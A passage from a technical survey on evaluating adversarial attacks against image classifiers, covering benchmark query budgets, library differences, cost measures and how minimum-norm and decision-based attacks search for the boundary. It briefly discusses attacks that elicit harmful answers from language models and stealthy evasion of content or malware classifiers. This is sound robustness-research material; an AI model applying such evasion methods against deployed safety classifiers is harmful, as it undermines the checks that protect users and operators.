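Attacks usually process images in batches, and some images reach the limit before others, so stopping the program would cause trouble. Step 5 instead returns a zero gradient and a correct prediction for images that have reached the limit. The attack's code then keeps running without an error, but those images make no further progress.

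Step 4 matters because many implementations return the last point they visited, which may be farther from the original input than an earlier one or not adversarial. The benchmark therefore measures the best result the search found. Someone who runs the same library without the wrapper may get larger distances, so AttackBench saves both the distance the attack returned and the best one in its files.

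The query budget is 2,000, equivalent to the common setting of 1,000 steps for an attack like DDN. Fixed-budget attacks must split these queries among ten runs at different values of ε. For ℓ2, the search starts at ε = 1, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once there has been both a success and a failure, the remaining runs are used for a binary search.

Suppose the true distance is 0.3 and the attack succeeds whenever success is possible. The runs at 1 and 0.5 succeed and the run at 0.25 fails, which leaves an interval of length 0.25. Seven more runs reduce it to 0.25/2⁷, or about 0.002. The search over epsilon is precise enough, but each run has only about 200 queries, or 100 gradient steps, to find an adversarial example.

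### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench keeps each library's default settings, so it also shows how much they matter. The clearest case is APGD in ART (the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox). With the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, ART's version has an optimality score of 0.26, compared with 0.91 for the original code. A score of 1 would mean matching the best distance from any attack on every image.

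Cinà and colleagues found in the code that ART restarts APGD from five random points by default, while the original uses one. The restarts use up queries at large values of epsilon, so the search ends before trying small ones. The counts partly support this explanation. ART's version took fewer than half as many gradient steps, averaging 354 backward passes per image against the original's 755. But it averaged 1,176 queries in total, well below the limit of 2,000, so for many images the search cannot have run out of queries.

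The default's effect on the score also depends on the norm and the model, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a fixed factor. In ℓ2, ART's APGD scored 0.958 on the undefended network, close to the original's 0.979, but on one of the robust networks it scored 0.54 compared with the original's 0.96.

Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models in ℓ2, ART's version of DeepFool made 1,341 backward passes per image, while Foolbox's made 255. Despite the extra passes, ART's version fooled the models on only 84.9% of images, compared with 98.6% for Foolbox's, and had a lower optimality score.

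The averages understate the gap on most models, because Foolbox's figure includes one model on which it made 997 backward passes. On the undefended network, the counts were:

| Version of DeepFool | Forward passes | Backward passes | Success rate | Optimality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool authors' code | 4 | 24 | 96.3% | 0.67 |
| Foolbox | 81 | 80 | 100% | 0.67 |
| ART | 334 | 1,666 | 78.1% | 0.48 |

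ART's version of DeepFool used the entire query budget on this model and two others. Cinà and colleagues don't explain why. DeepFool's query count on the same network could be 28, 161 or 2,000, depending on the implementation, so a comparison has to name the library, and preferably the version and settings.

Some score differences between libraries are unrelated to queries. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original APGD code scored 0.36 and the AdvLib version scored 0.96. The only difference Cinà and colleagues mention is that the two use different loss functions by default.

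### Averaging over successes only

Papers on black-box attacks often fix epsilon, stop each attack at its first success, and report the average number of queries. They count only forward passes, since these attacks make no backward passes through the target. The average usually covers only successful attacks, which creates the same bias as averaging distances over successes. An attack that fails on hard images therefore appears to need few queries.

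For example, Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 MNIST images with a limit of 10,000 queries each. SignOPT builds on OPT, an earlier attack. The last column is an added calculation that counts each failure as the full 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Mean queries, successes only | Success rate | Mean queries, failures charged 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 3,261 | 20.9% | 8,592 |
| SignOPT | 3,784 | 62.8% | 6,097 |
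| HSJA | 162 | 91.2% | 1,027 |
| RayS | 107 | 100% | 107 |

When each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, SignOPT uses about 2,500 fewer queries than OPT on average. SignOPT's average is 0.628 × 3,784 + 0.372 × 10,000 = 6,097, up to rounding. The usual average, which leaves out failures, is lower for OPT, but Chen and Gu warn against concluding from it that OPT needs fewer queries, because OPT succeeded only on the most vulnerable images.

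Averaging queries over successful attacks only can change which attack looks best. On Inception V3, an ImageNet network, HSJA averaged 652 queries and RayS 748, but HSJA succeeded on 23.7% of the images and RayS on 98.9%. Including the queries used on failed images raises HSJA's average to about 7,785 and RayS's to 850.

*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduces SWITCH, which follows gradients from a substitute model and reverses direction when they stop helping. On one CIFAR-10 network, a simplified version that never reverses succeeded on 39.8% of the images and averaged 152 queries per success, while the full version succeeded on 90% and averaged 490. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries changes the averages to about 6,080 for the simplified version and 1,441 for the full one. The paper reports averages over successes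 in the main text and averages that include failures in its supplement.

Counting each failure as using the full query limit gives a lower bound on the true average, because an attack that fails after 10,000 queries would have needed more to succeed. The average depends on the limit, so it can be compared only between attacks with the same limit. Attacks that stop before reaching the limit complicate the count further. *Fair ASR* (2026), which applies the same rule to attacks that try to get harmful answers from language models, omits the average for attacks with a fixed list of prompts shorter than the query limit.

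The other remedy is to plot the success rate against the number of queries, as Chen and Gu also do. The two remedies are closely related. Let S(b) be the share of images on which the attack has succeeded after b queries, and B the limit. An image that uses c queries counts as unsolved at b = 0, 1, ..., c − 1, which is c values. Adding up over all images and dividing by their number gives

mean queries with failures charged B = Σ (1 − S(b)), for b from 0 to B − 1.

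For example, suppose an attack has a limit of 4 queries on each of three images. It succeeds on the first after 1 query and on the second after 3, and fails on the third, which counts as 4. The mean is (1 + 3 + 4)/3 = 8/3. The unsolved shares after 0, 1, 2 and 3 queries are 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which also add up to 8/3. The mean is therefore the area above the success curve, much as the capped mean distance is the area under the robustness curve. Success curves contain more information than the means, because they also show which attack has succeeded on more images at every smaller limit.

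Minimum-norm attacks need a different plot because they usually keep refining the perturbation until the queries run out, so the average number of queries spent is not very informative. Scionis and colleagues record the smallest distance found so far every 10 queries, which shows how the estimate improves and lets them read off the result at any smaller query budget from a single run.

### Running time and batching

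Two attacks with the same number of queries can take very different amounts of time. On one CIFAR-10 model, Cinà and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method from four libraries, with a search over epsilon. All four made 40 forward and 20 backward passes and had the same success rate and optimality score, but their running times ranged from 1.4 to 18.4 seconds.

Attacks that make similar numbers of queries often differ in running time because of batching. A graphics processor handles many images at once, so one pass over 128 images takes much less time than 128 separate passes. But a search over epsilon soon requires a different epsilon for each image, and of the libraries in the benchmark, only AdvLib supports this. AdvLib's PGD took 282 seconds on CIFAR-10, while Foolbox's BIM, a very similar attack with almost the same number of passes, took 692 seconds. When the benchmark processed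 one image at a time, they took 10.0 and 10.2 seconds. The gap in the first test therefore probably came from how the libraries batch images, not from the attacks.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks, argue that attacks should be compared by running time instead of iterations. An attacker with half an hour doesn't care how many iterations fit into it, and setting an equal number of iterations stops a fast attack that could have continued. In their tests of transfer attacks, SMI-FGSM had a slightly higher success rate than MIDI-FGSM after 100 iterations, but MIDI-FGSM was ahead after 30 minutes per batch because it ran nearly twice as fast.

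For attacks that query the target, Suya and colleagues recommend reporting running time alongside queries. They compared RayS with BayesOpt, a decision-based attack that chooses each query using a statistical model of the target's responses. BayesOpt had the higher success rate at low numbers of queries, but RayS did far better when they measured computing time on the attacker's machine. BayesOpt is the better choice if queries are scarce, and RayS if they are plentiful.

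Running time is the right measure for choosing which code to run on one's own hardware, but a poor measure of an algorithm, as the method repeated four times above shows. Times from different machines are also not comparable. Suya and colleagues ran only one experiment at a time so that other jobs would not distort the measurements.

### Computation and memory

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the computation used by attacks on language models in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). They estimate that a forward pass takes 2NL operations for a model with N parameters and an input of L tokens (words or pieces of words), and that a backward pass takes about twice as many. Unlike a query count, this measure accounts for model size and for how much computation each step of an attack needs. One step of GCG, a gradient-based attack,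 needs one backward pass and 128 forward passes to choose its next change, while an attack that fills in ready-made templates needs none of these passes.

The number of operations is a good measure of what a method requires in principle, but it can't predict how long a particular program will take. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that rankings by operations also hold for time, energy and money, up to a factor that depends on the hardware or contract. That would be true if the factor were the same for every attack, but in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, it varied more than tenfold between libraries that did the same work.

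A count of operations can also include work outside the target model. SWITCH computes a gradient on its substitute model in every iteration, which its query count leaves out. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) gives separate counts for the two kinds of work. Its attack uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise over T steps. The basic version makes up to (T + 1)Q queries to the target, where Q sets the number at each stage, and 2T noise predictions with the diffusion model. An attacker who pays for access to the target may care only about the queries, but for an evaluator with a copy of the target, both add computing time.

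Memory is more often a constraint on experiments than something they measure. BayesOpt stores a matrix that grows with the number of past queries, so long runs are slow and use a lot of memory. Suya and colleagues limited it to 1,000 queries and RayS to 10,000, following the original papers. In their tests of transfer attacks, they used batches of five images so that every attack would fit on an 11-gigabyte graphics card. Using the same batch size for every attack makes the test uniform, but it can hide the advantage of an attack that could run in much larger batches.

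### Money and unequal queries

When the target is a commercial service, the natural cost to measure is the price per call. If that price is fixed, the total is proportional to the number of forward passes, so a plain count is the right measure. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) acknowledges this but argues that queries rarely have equal consequences when the model's job is to detect malware or forbidden content. A query the model flags may lead to extra checks or a blocked account, while one it classifies as harmless attracts no attention.

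Attacks designed to avoid flagged queries often make more queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these attacks give harmless queries no weight. It proposes minimizing the number of harmless queries plus c times the number of flagged ones, where c is the weight of a flagged query relative to a harmless one and can take any value.

Suppose attack A makes 1,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, and attack B makes 2,000, 100 of them flagged. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, A costs 500 + 500c and B costs 1,900 + 100c. The totals are equal at c = 3.5, so A has the lower cost when c is smaller and B when c is larger. A would always rank first in a paper that reports only total queries, and B would always rank first in one that reports only flagged queries.

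An evaluator measuring distances on their own copy of a model can count flagged queries the same as any others. For claims about attacks on a live system, even a total that gives flagged queries extra weight may be too generous to the attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes that the stealthier attacks still make a few hundred flagged queries, enough to alert a defender. In that situation, it is better to set a hard limit on flagged queries and count any attack that exceeds it as a failure, however few queries it makes in total.

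## How white-box estimators search for the boundary

A white-box estimator can use the model's scores and gradient at a point to estimate how far that point is from the decision boundary. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier but usually wrong for a deep network, and the main attack designs differ in how they correct it.

### The first-order distance estimate

Let L be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. L is positive while the model is right, zero on the boundary and negative once the model is wrong. If the model were linear around x, the distance formula for linear classifiers would give

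distance ≈ L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖_q,

where q marks the dual norm. In the linear example, this gives the exact ℓ2 distance of 1 from one forward and one backward pass. The same two queries also give the exact ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances, through the other dual norms.

The formula works only with a loss that equals zero on the boundary. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it equals ln 2 when two classes tie at one half each. An attack can still use cross-entropy to choose its direction, but not to estimate the distance.

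To see what happens on a curved boundary, add one term to the score:

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 + 2.5(x₁ − 2)².

At the input (2, 1), the new term and its gradient are zero, so the estimate is still 1. But a step of length 1 against the gradient, (−0.6, −0.8), now leaves a score of 0.9, so the model is still right. The nearest boundary point is at δ = (−0.343, −1.066), a distance of 1.120, so the first-order estimate is too low. Unlike the distance to an adversarial example, the estimate isn't an upper bound, so attacks use it to choose the next point to try rather than report it as the final distance.

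### DeepFool: repeated linearization

DeepFool applies the estimate again from each new point:

1. Compute the scores and the gradient of each class's score.
2. For each wrong class, divide its gap to the original class by the dual norm of the gap's gradient.
3. Move to the estimated boundary of the class with the smallest result.
4. Stop if the prediction has changed. Otherwise, return to step 1.

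Step 2 needs a gradient for every class because the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. If a class trails the top score by 2 and the gradient of that score gap has length 1, its boundary is about 2 away. The boundary of a class that trails by 3 is closer, about 0.5 away, if its gap's gradient has length 6.

In the curved example, DeepFool first moves to (−0.6, −0.8), where the score is 0.9 and the gradient is (0, 4). It then moves 0.9/4 = 0.225 along the second coordinate and reaches the boundary at (−0.6, −1.025). That point is 1.188 from the input, or 1.211 after DeepFool's 2% extension, while the true distance to the boundary is 1.120. DeepFool needs only one gradient per step with two classes, so the search takes five queries, including a last forward pass to check the prediction.

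The error comes from the first step, where DeepFool moved the first coordinate by −0.6 when −0.343 would have been best. Later steps did not correct this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool is Newton's method when there are two classes, and they describe it as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation. Newton's method finds a point where the score is zero, but not necessarily the one nearest to the original input.

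DeepFool stops when it first crosses the decision boundary, usually within three iterations, so more queries do not improve its estimate. If it hasn't crossed by then, more iterations may not help either. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) allowed DeepFool 100 iterations on an MNIST network. It computed 98 gradients on average and still failed on 24.6% of the images.

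After first crossing the boundary, FAB and BB keep moving along it toward the original input. This corrects the kind of error DeepFool makes, but each step requires solving a small optimization problem. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) reports that ℓ2 attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network took 84 milliseconds per query for FAB, 27 for BB and 25 for FMN.

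### Carlini-Wagner: a penalty with an unknown weight

C&W includes the distance in the quantity it minimizes. To cause any error in the ℓ2 norm, it looks for the δ that minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(L(x + δ), 0).

The first term is smaller for smaller perturbations. The second, weighted by c, is a penalty that applies only while the model still classifies the perturbed input correctly.

In the linear example, the best δ points along (−0.6, −0.8), so only its length t is unknown, and the objective is t² + c · max(5 − 5t, 0). Before the boundary at t = 1, the minimum is at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.2, the minimum is at t = 0.5, halfway to the boundary, so the attack finds no adversarial example. It reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.4. For any linear classifier, this threshold is 2d/‖w‖₂, where d is the distance to the boundary. C&W has to search for c because the right value depends on d,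 which is not known in advance.

With a very large c, the minimum in this example stays the same but is harder to reach. When c = 100, the gradient just before the boundary is 500 for the penalty and 2 for the distance term, so the search jumps well past the boundary and returns slowly. On a deep network, the search may also move to whichever part of the boundary is easiest to reach and get stuck there. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* therefore uses the smallest c that succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best distance for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

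No single weight c suits every image. Rony and colleagues found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and that attacks on networks trained to resist them often required larger values.

The original attack tries 20 weights with 10,000 steps each, which comes to 400,000 queries for one image. Most of the steps within each run add little, since the optimizer reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. But cutting the total sharply makes the attack find much larger perturbations. On an ImageNet network, Rony and colleagues got a median distance of 0.398 with nine weights and up to 10,000 steps each, and 1.338 with four weights and 25 steps each.

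Even with the right weight, gradient descent can end in a local minimum, a point that no small change improves but that is not the nearest adversarial example. The original paper's remedy is to restart from several random points near the image, which multiplies the number of gradient computations.

The penalty also works badly in ℓ∞. That norm depends only on the largest coordinate of the perturbation, so its gradient is zero for every other coordinate, even one that is almost as large. The search shrinks the largest coordinate, another becomes the largest, and the two alternate. The paper's ℓ∞ attack instead penalizes every coordinate above a threshold τ, and multiplies τ by 0.9 whenever all coordinates are below it.

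### Projected gradient descent with a size search

PGD fixes a radius ε, takes a step that makes the model more wrong, and projects the result back if it lies further than ε from the input. Each step uses one forward and one backward pass. Estimating distance with PGD requires a search for ε instead of the weight c.

This binary search can overestimate the distance because it rules out any perturbation size at which a run fails, even though a failed run doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists at that size. Suppose an ℓ∞ search starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure, as in Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, and the true distance is 1.5/255. The run at 1/255 must fail. If the run at 2/255 also fails because it had too few steps, and the run at 4/255 succeeds, all later runs use values between 2/255 and 4/255, so the final answer can't be below 2/255, however many runs follow.

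An attack can use extra queries to try more values of ε or to take more steps at each value. In the curved example, only more steps would help. A single step of length ε against the first gradient leaves a score of 5 − 5ε + 0.9ε², which falls below zero only at ε = 1.308. Even with a perfect search over ε, a one-step attack would therefore return 1.308, which is 17% too large. At ε = 1.15, one step fails, but a second step of the same length, using the gradient at the new point, succeeds after projection.

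The benefit of extra steps depends on their size. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced APGD and compared it with PGD at several fixed step sizes. Under PGD, the loss and the model's accuracy soon stopped changing, while APGD continued to improve. APGD starts with large steps, halves them at checkpoints if progress has stalled, and returns to the best point found so far. It spaces the checkpoints according to the total number of iterations, so it can use a longer run to make progress instead of repeating the same small oscillation.

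### DDN: a radius that changes at every step

DDN doesn't finish a run before changing the radius. It adjusts the radius after every gradient step:

- If the current point is adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
- Take a step of length α along the gradient of cross-entropy, ignoring the gradient's size.
- Rescale the perturbation to length exactly ε, and clip the image to the valid range.

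The attack by Rony and colleagues has no outer search. It starts at a radius of ε = 1 with γ = 0.05, and reduces α from 1 to 0.01 over the run. They chose γ so that 100 iterations could shrink the radius to about 0.006, small enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one intensity level in one pixel.

Near the boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure, so the radius alternately shrinks and grows. One decrease and one increase multiply it by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975 when γ = 0.05, so the successful radius falls by 0.25% every two iterations. Rony and colleagues present this as a finer search for the best radius.

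Their results on undefended networks show how much the two attacks gain from additional gradients:

| Attack and setting | CIFAR-10: gradients | CIFAR-10: median ℓ2 | ImageNet: gradients | ImageNet: median ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, 4 weights × 25 steps | 60 | 0.154 | 63 | 1.338 |
| C&W, 9 weights × 10,000 steps | 36,009 | 0.145 | 21,309 | 0.398 |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 100 | 0.133 | 100 | 0.323 |
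| DDN, 300 iterations | 300 | 0.132 | 300 | 0.321 |
| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1,000 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 0.319 |

Running DDN for ten times as many iterations lowered its median by only about 1% on each dataset. This doesn't prove that 0.319 is close to the true median, because DDN follows one path from the original image. More iterations refine the boundary point at the end of that path but don't search for a nearer one elsewhere.

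### FMN: the same idea for other norms

FMN adapts DDN to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. DDN stretches a perturbation that is shorter than ε as well as shrinking one that is longer, which Pintor and colleagues say hinders the search in other norms, especially sparse ones. FMN only shrinks. It also uses L instead of cross-entropy, which lets it set the first radius from the first-order estimate, and it reduces γ during the run. In pseudocode:

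```
input: image x, correct class y, norm p with dual q, iterations K
δ ← 0;  ε ← 0;  best ← none
for k = 1 to K:
    L ← score of y − highest other score, at x + δ    (forward pass)
    g ← gradient of L at x + δ                        (backward pass)
    if L < 0:                          (the model is wrong)
        if best = none or ‖δ‖_p ≤ ‖best‖_p:  best ← δ
        ε ← min( (1 − γ_k) ε, ‖best‖_p )
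    else if best = none:               (no success yet)
        ε ← ‖δ‖_p + L / ‖g‖_q
    else:                              (success earlier, not now)
        ε ← (1 + γ_k) ε
    δ ← δ − α_k g / ‖g‖_2
    δ ← nearest perturbation to δ with p-norm at most ε
    δ ← δ clipped so that x + δ is a valid image
return x + best
```

Only the projection, on the third-to-last line, and the two norms depend on p. For ℓ2, the projection scales δ down. For ℓ∞, it cuts each coordinate to at most ε, and for ℓ0 it keeps the ε largest coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Both γ and α follow a cosine schedule. For γ, this is

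γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

which falls slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again at the end.

The table below traces six iterations in ℓ2 on the curved example, where L is the score itself. It uses α = 1 and γ = 0.05, two of the starting values in Pintor and colleagues' experiments. The schedule hardly changes either value early in a run of 1,000 iterations.

| Iteration | L | Smallest success so far | New ε | New δ |
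|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.000 | none | 1.000 | (−0.600, −0.800) |
| 2 | 0.900 | none | 1.225 | (−0.387, −1.162) |
| 3 | −0.436 | 1.225 | 1.164 | (−0.337, −1.114) |
| 4 | −0.183 | 1.164 | 1.106 | (−0.332, −1.055) |
| 5 | 0.061 | 1.164 | 1.161 | (−0.358, −1.104) |
| 6 | −0.171 | 1.161 | 1.103 | (−0.330, −1.052) |

The first two iterations set the radius by the first-order estimate, which gives 5/5 = 1 and then 1 + 0.9/4 = 1.225. The second radius is large enough for the model to fail, so iterations 3 and 4 each cut it by 5%. The resulting radius of 1.106 is below the true distance of 1.120, so no adversarial example exists within it, and iteration 5 increases it again.

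FMN also corrects DeepFool's mistake. Both attacks begin by moving the first coordinate to −0.6, but at each iteration FMN adds a new gradient step and then shrinks the whole perturbation, which reduces the influence of earlier steps. By iteration 3, the first coordinate is −0.337, close to the ideal −0.343. The forward pass in iteration 4 confirms an adversarial example at a distance of 1.164, already closer than DeepFool's. That pass is the seventh query, two more than DeepFool needed.

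From then on, γ is too large, and iterations 5 and 6 lower the best distance only from 1.164 to 1.161. With γ = 0.01, three more cuts from 1.164 would have reached 1.129 without leaving the adversarial region. But if γ were that small from the start, FMN would be slow to approach the boundary after a first success far beyond it. FMN therefore starts with a large γ and reduces it.

The loop in the pseudocode never tests the point that its last iteration produces, so one more forward pass might improve the result. On an exactly linear model, iteration 1 can land on the boundary, where L = 0. The attack has not succeeded at that point, but the radius does not increase either, so in exact arithmetic the attack would stay there.

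FMN, like DDN, ends near a local minimum. Unlike DDN, it can also start with a radius too large to limit the search usefully, because L/‖g‖_q is very large when the gradient around the original image is close to zero. Pintor and colleagues suspect that flat regions and noisy gradients explain why DDN found a smaller median ℓ2 distance than FMN (0.79 against 0.94) on one MNIST network trained for certified robustness. They suggest averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, which would take more queries per step. FMN can also start from an image of another class, which a 10-step binary search first brings near the boundary by moving it toward the original.

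FMN needs many more iterations on some models than on others. Pintor and colleagues counted the forward passes it took to get within 10% of its result after 1,000 passes. On an undefended MNIST network, it needed 16 in ℓ2 and 21 in ℓ1. On the certified one, it needed 190 and 631. A query budget that is large enough for one model may therefore stop the same attack too early on another.

The schedules also make results at smaller query budgets harder to interpret. After 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run, α and γ are still close to their starting values, while a run planned for 100 iterations would have finished reducing them. FMN would therefore probably find a smaller distance in a run planned for 100 iterations than it has found by iteration 100 of the longer run. The same problem applies to DDN's step size and APGD's checkpoints. Because the planned length affects every update, Pintor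 and colleagues ran DDN with both 200 and 1,000 iterations.

### APGDmin: adapting the radius within an APGD run

APGDmin, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in July 2026, replaces the size search around APGD with a radius update like FMN's. It sets the first radius from the first-order estimate, then shrinks the radius toward the best distance after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The rate of change follows a cosine schedule. APGDmin supports ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

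APGDmin adapts APGD's steps to a changing radius in two ways. When the radius changes, the step size changes by the same factor, so a cut from 1 to 0.95 reduces a step of 0.2 to 0.19. Without this, steps would grow relative to the search region as the radius shrinks. At checkpoints, APGDmin halves the step size and returns to the closest adversarial example so far, whereas the original APGD returns to the point with the highest loss, which may be further away.

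Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipping to valid pixel values doesn't generally give the nearest point that satisfies both limits. APGDmin keeps the exact projection from the ℓ1 version of APGD, which handles both limits together. It also keeps that version's sparse steps, which change only some of the coordinates, but drops momentum.

With 1,000 queries, a size search that tried ten values of ε would have only 50 steps for each, and most of those runs would be at sizes far from the final answer. APGDmin has 500 steps in a single run, and once it finds the boundary, it can use all the remaining steps near it. However, its result depends on one path. Returning to the best example so far refines that solution but makes the attack less likely to find a separate, nearer part of the boundary. Further queries are then more useful for a new random start or a different target class than for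 a longer run, and each of these can take another 1,000 queries.

### Features that strong attacks share

Cinà and colleagues looked for features common to the best-ranked attacks in their benchmark. Nearly all normalize the gradient or apply a linear projection to it, so that step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. They also usually reduce the step size during the run, and no attack that ranked first used a fixed one. Momentum and the Adam optimizer, which C&W uses, appeared only occasionally.

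This is only an observed association, because Cinà and colleagues ran complete attacks with their default settings and did not do an ablation, which would remove one feature at a time and measure the effect. The strong attacks may rank highly because of something else they share. Several are also related. FMN, for example, is a modification of DDN, so the two aren't independent evidence. The two features also aren't enough to make an attack strong, since ART's version of APGD has both and was still among the worst attacks in ℓ1.

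Gradient measurements also suggest that normalization helps. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the average gradient of a cross-entropy objective was 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. If step length were proportional to the gradient, a multiplier large enough to move the attack away from the original image would later send it far past the boundary. Normalizing the gradient avoids this problem, as does C&W's use of score differences, which change much more evenly between the original image and the adversarial example.

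The comparison between APGD and fixed-step PGD is closer to a controlled test of shrinking steps, because it uses the same models and iteration counts and includes PGD with and without momentum. But APGD also returns to its best point at checkpoints, so the gain may not come from the step size alone. The comparison also measures loss and accuracy at a fixed epsilon, and a method that does better there doesn't necessarily find smaller distances. A direct test for minimum-norm attacks would run FMN with tuned constant values of α and γ and compare the distances with those from the usual schedule at the same query budget.

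## How black-box estimators search for the boundary

Without gradients or class scores, a query shows only which side of the decision boundary a point is on, not how far away the boundary is. Decision-based estimators therefore make most of their queries close to the boundary, where a small step can change the class.

### Locating the boundary along one direction

Suppose the model misclassifies a point at distance 4 from the input in some direction. A binary search halves the range between the input and that point with each query, always keeping a correctly classified point at one end and a misclassified one at the other. Locating the boundary to within 0.01 takes nine queries, which reduce the range from 4 to about 0.008. The search returns the misclassified end of the final range as the adversarial example.

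The search finds a crossing, but not necessarily the nearest one. Suppose the model is wrong between distances 1 and 1.5, right between 1.5 and 2.8, and wrong again from there to 4. The first query, at 2, returns the correct class, so the search discards everything nearer and ends at 2.8. Querying at short, regular intervals would find the crossing at 1 but require many more queries.

Choosing the direction is much harder than searching along it. In the linear example, half of all directions never reach the boundary, and an image has thousands of coordinates instead of two. Decision-based estimators differ mainly in how they choose the next direction to try.

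### Random walks along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they describe as the first effective decision-based attack for datasets like ImageNet. It starts from an image of random pixel values that the model misclassifies, and then repeats these steps:

1. Take a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original image unchanged.
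2. Query the new point, and discard it if the model classifies it correctly.
3. Otherwise, move a little closer to the original image.
4. Query again, and keep the new point if the model still gets it wrong.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of these steps should stay on the adversarial side. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer than half do, and lengthens it when about half or more do. It has converged when the inward step is close to zero.

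On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million forward passes per image across 20 images. The median ℓ2 distance on that network was about 0.12, assuming the reported scores use pixel values from 0 to 1. Most of the queries refined an already small perturbation, and Brendel and colleagues note that far fewer are enough to make the change imperceptible.

Ten runs of the attack on the same image ended at two boundary points, at similar distances from it. As with the white-box methods, convergence therefore doesn't show that the attack has found the nearest part of the boundary.

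### Estimating a gradient from predicted classes

HopSkipJump (HSJA in the results above) replaces the random walk with an estimate of which way the boundary faces. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as alternating between a gradient estimate at a boundary point and a binary search back toward the original image.

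The estimate comes from the predicted classes at random points near the boundary. In the linear example, suppose the attack tries the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) from a boundary point. Both lead to correctly classified points, so the attack reverses both steps and adds them to get (−1, −1). The direction that lowers the score fastest is (−3, −4), and the cosine of the angle between it and the estimate is 0.99. Two queries are enough because the example has only two coordinates.

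OPT and SignOPT search for the direction in which the distance to the boundary is shortest. OPT changes the direction slightly and measures how much the distance changes, which takes a binary search each time. SignOPT only checks whether the change makes the distance shorter or longer, which takes a single query.

For example, the boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.25 along (0, −1). SignOPT can test a slight turn toward (−0.1, −1) by querying the point at distance 1.25 in the new direction. The score there is −0.35, so the model misclassifies the point and the boundary is nearer. A turn toward (0.1, −1) gives a score of 0.40, so the boundary is further away. SignOPT decides how to update the direction by adding up many random changes, after reversing those that lengthen the distance. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, SignOPT typically tries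 200 changes at each step.

Xu and colleagues derive how accurate such an estimate is. With q random, mutually perpendicular directions in d dimensions, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

(1/d) · (1 + 2(q − 1)/π).

With 200 directions, the cosine of the angle between an update and the best possible update is 0.20 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates and only 0.02 for a 299 by 299 colour image. Each update on the larger image is therefore almost at right angles to the best one, which explains why these attacks need so many updates.

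In December 2025, Xu and colleagues introduced ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to SignOPT. Along with the current direction, it keeps a second vector that accumulates past updates. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Mix the current direction with the momentum vector to get a look-ahead direction.
2. Estimate the gradient there from predicted classes, as SignOPT does, and measure the slope along that estimate.
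3. Update the current direction using the estimate, and the momentum vector using a scaled-up version of it.

The estimate captures only a small part of the true gradient, and the scaling corrects for this. For a 299 by 299 image and 200 directions, the factor is about 2,100.

Xu and colleagues prove that after T iterations, the distance the attack finds exceeds the shortest distance by an expected amount at most proportional to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for SignOPT. The proof covers an idealized version of the attack and assumes distance is a smooth, convex function of direction, which may not be true of a deep network.

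Momentum did not always help in experiments comparing ARS-OPT with SignOPT. On the Swin Transformer, an ImageNet network, ARS-OPT found smaller mean ℓ2 distances than SignOPT at every query budget from 2,000 to 10,000. On Inception-v4, its mean distance was smaller at 2,000 queries but slightly larger at 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000.

### Searching a fixed set of directions

RayS searches for the boundary without estimating a gradient. It considers only directions in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, flips some of the signs, and keeps the change if the boundary is nearer in the new direction. Chen and Gu chose these directions because the ℓ∞ perturbations that PGD finds mostly change every coordinate by the maximum amount.

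Suppose RayS has reached the direction (1, −1) in the linear example, and the input has no limits. At ℓ∞ distance r, the score is 5 + 3r − 4r = 5 − r, so the boundary is at distance 5. Flipping the first sign gives (−1, −1), where the score is 5 − 7r and the boundary is at distance 5/7, the true minimum.

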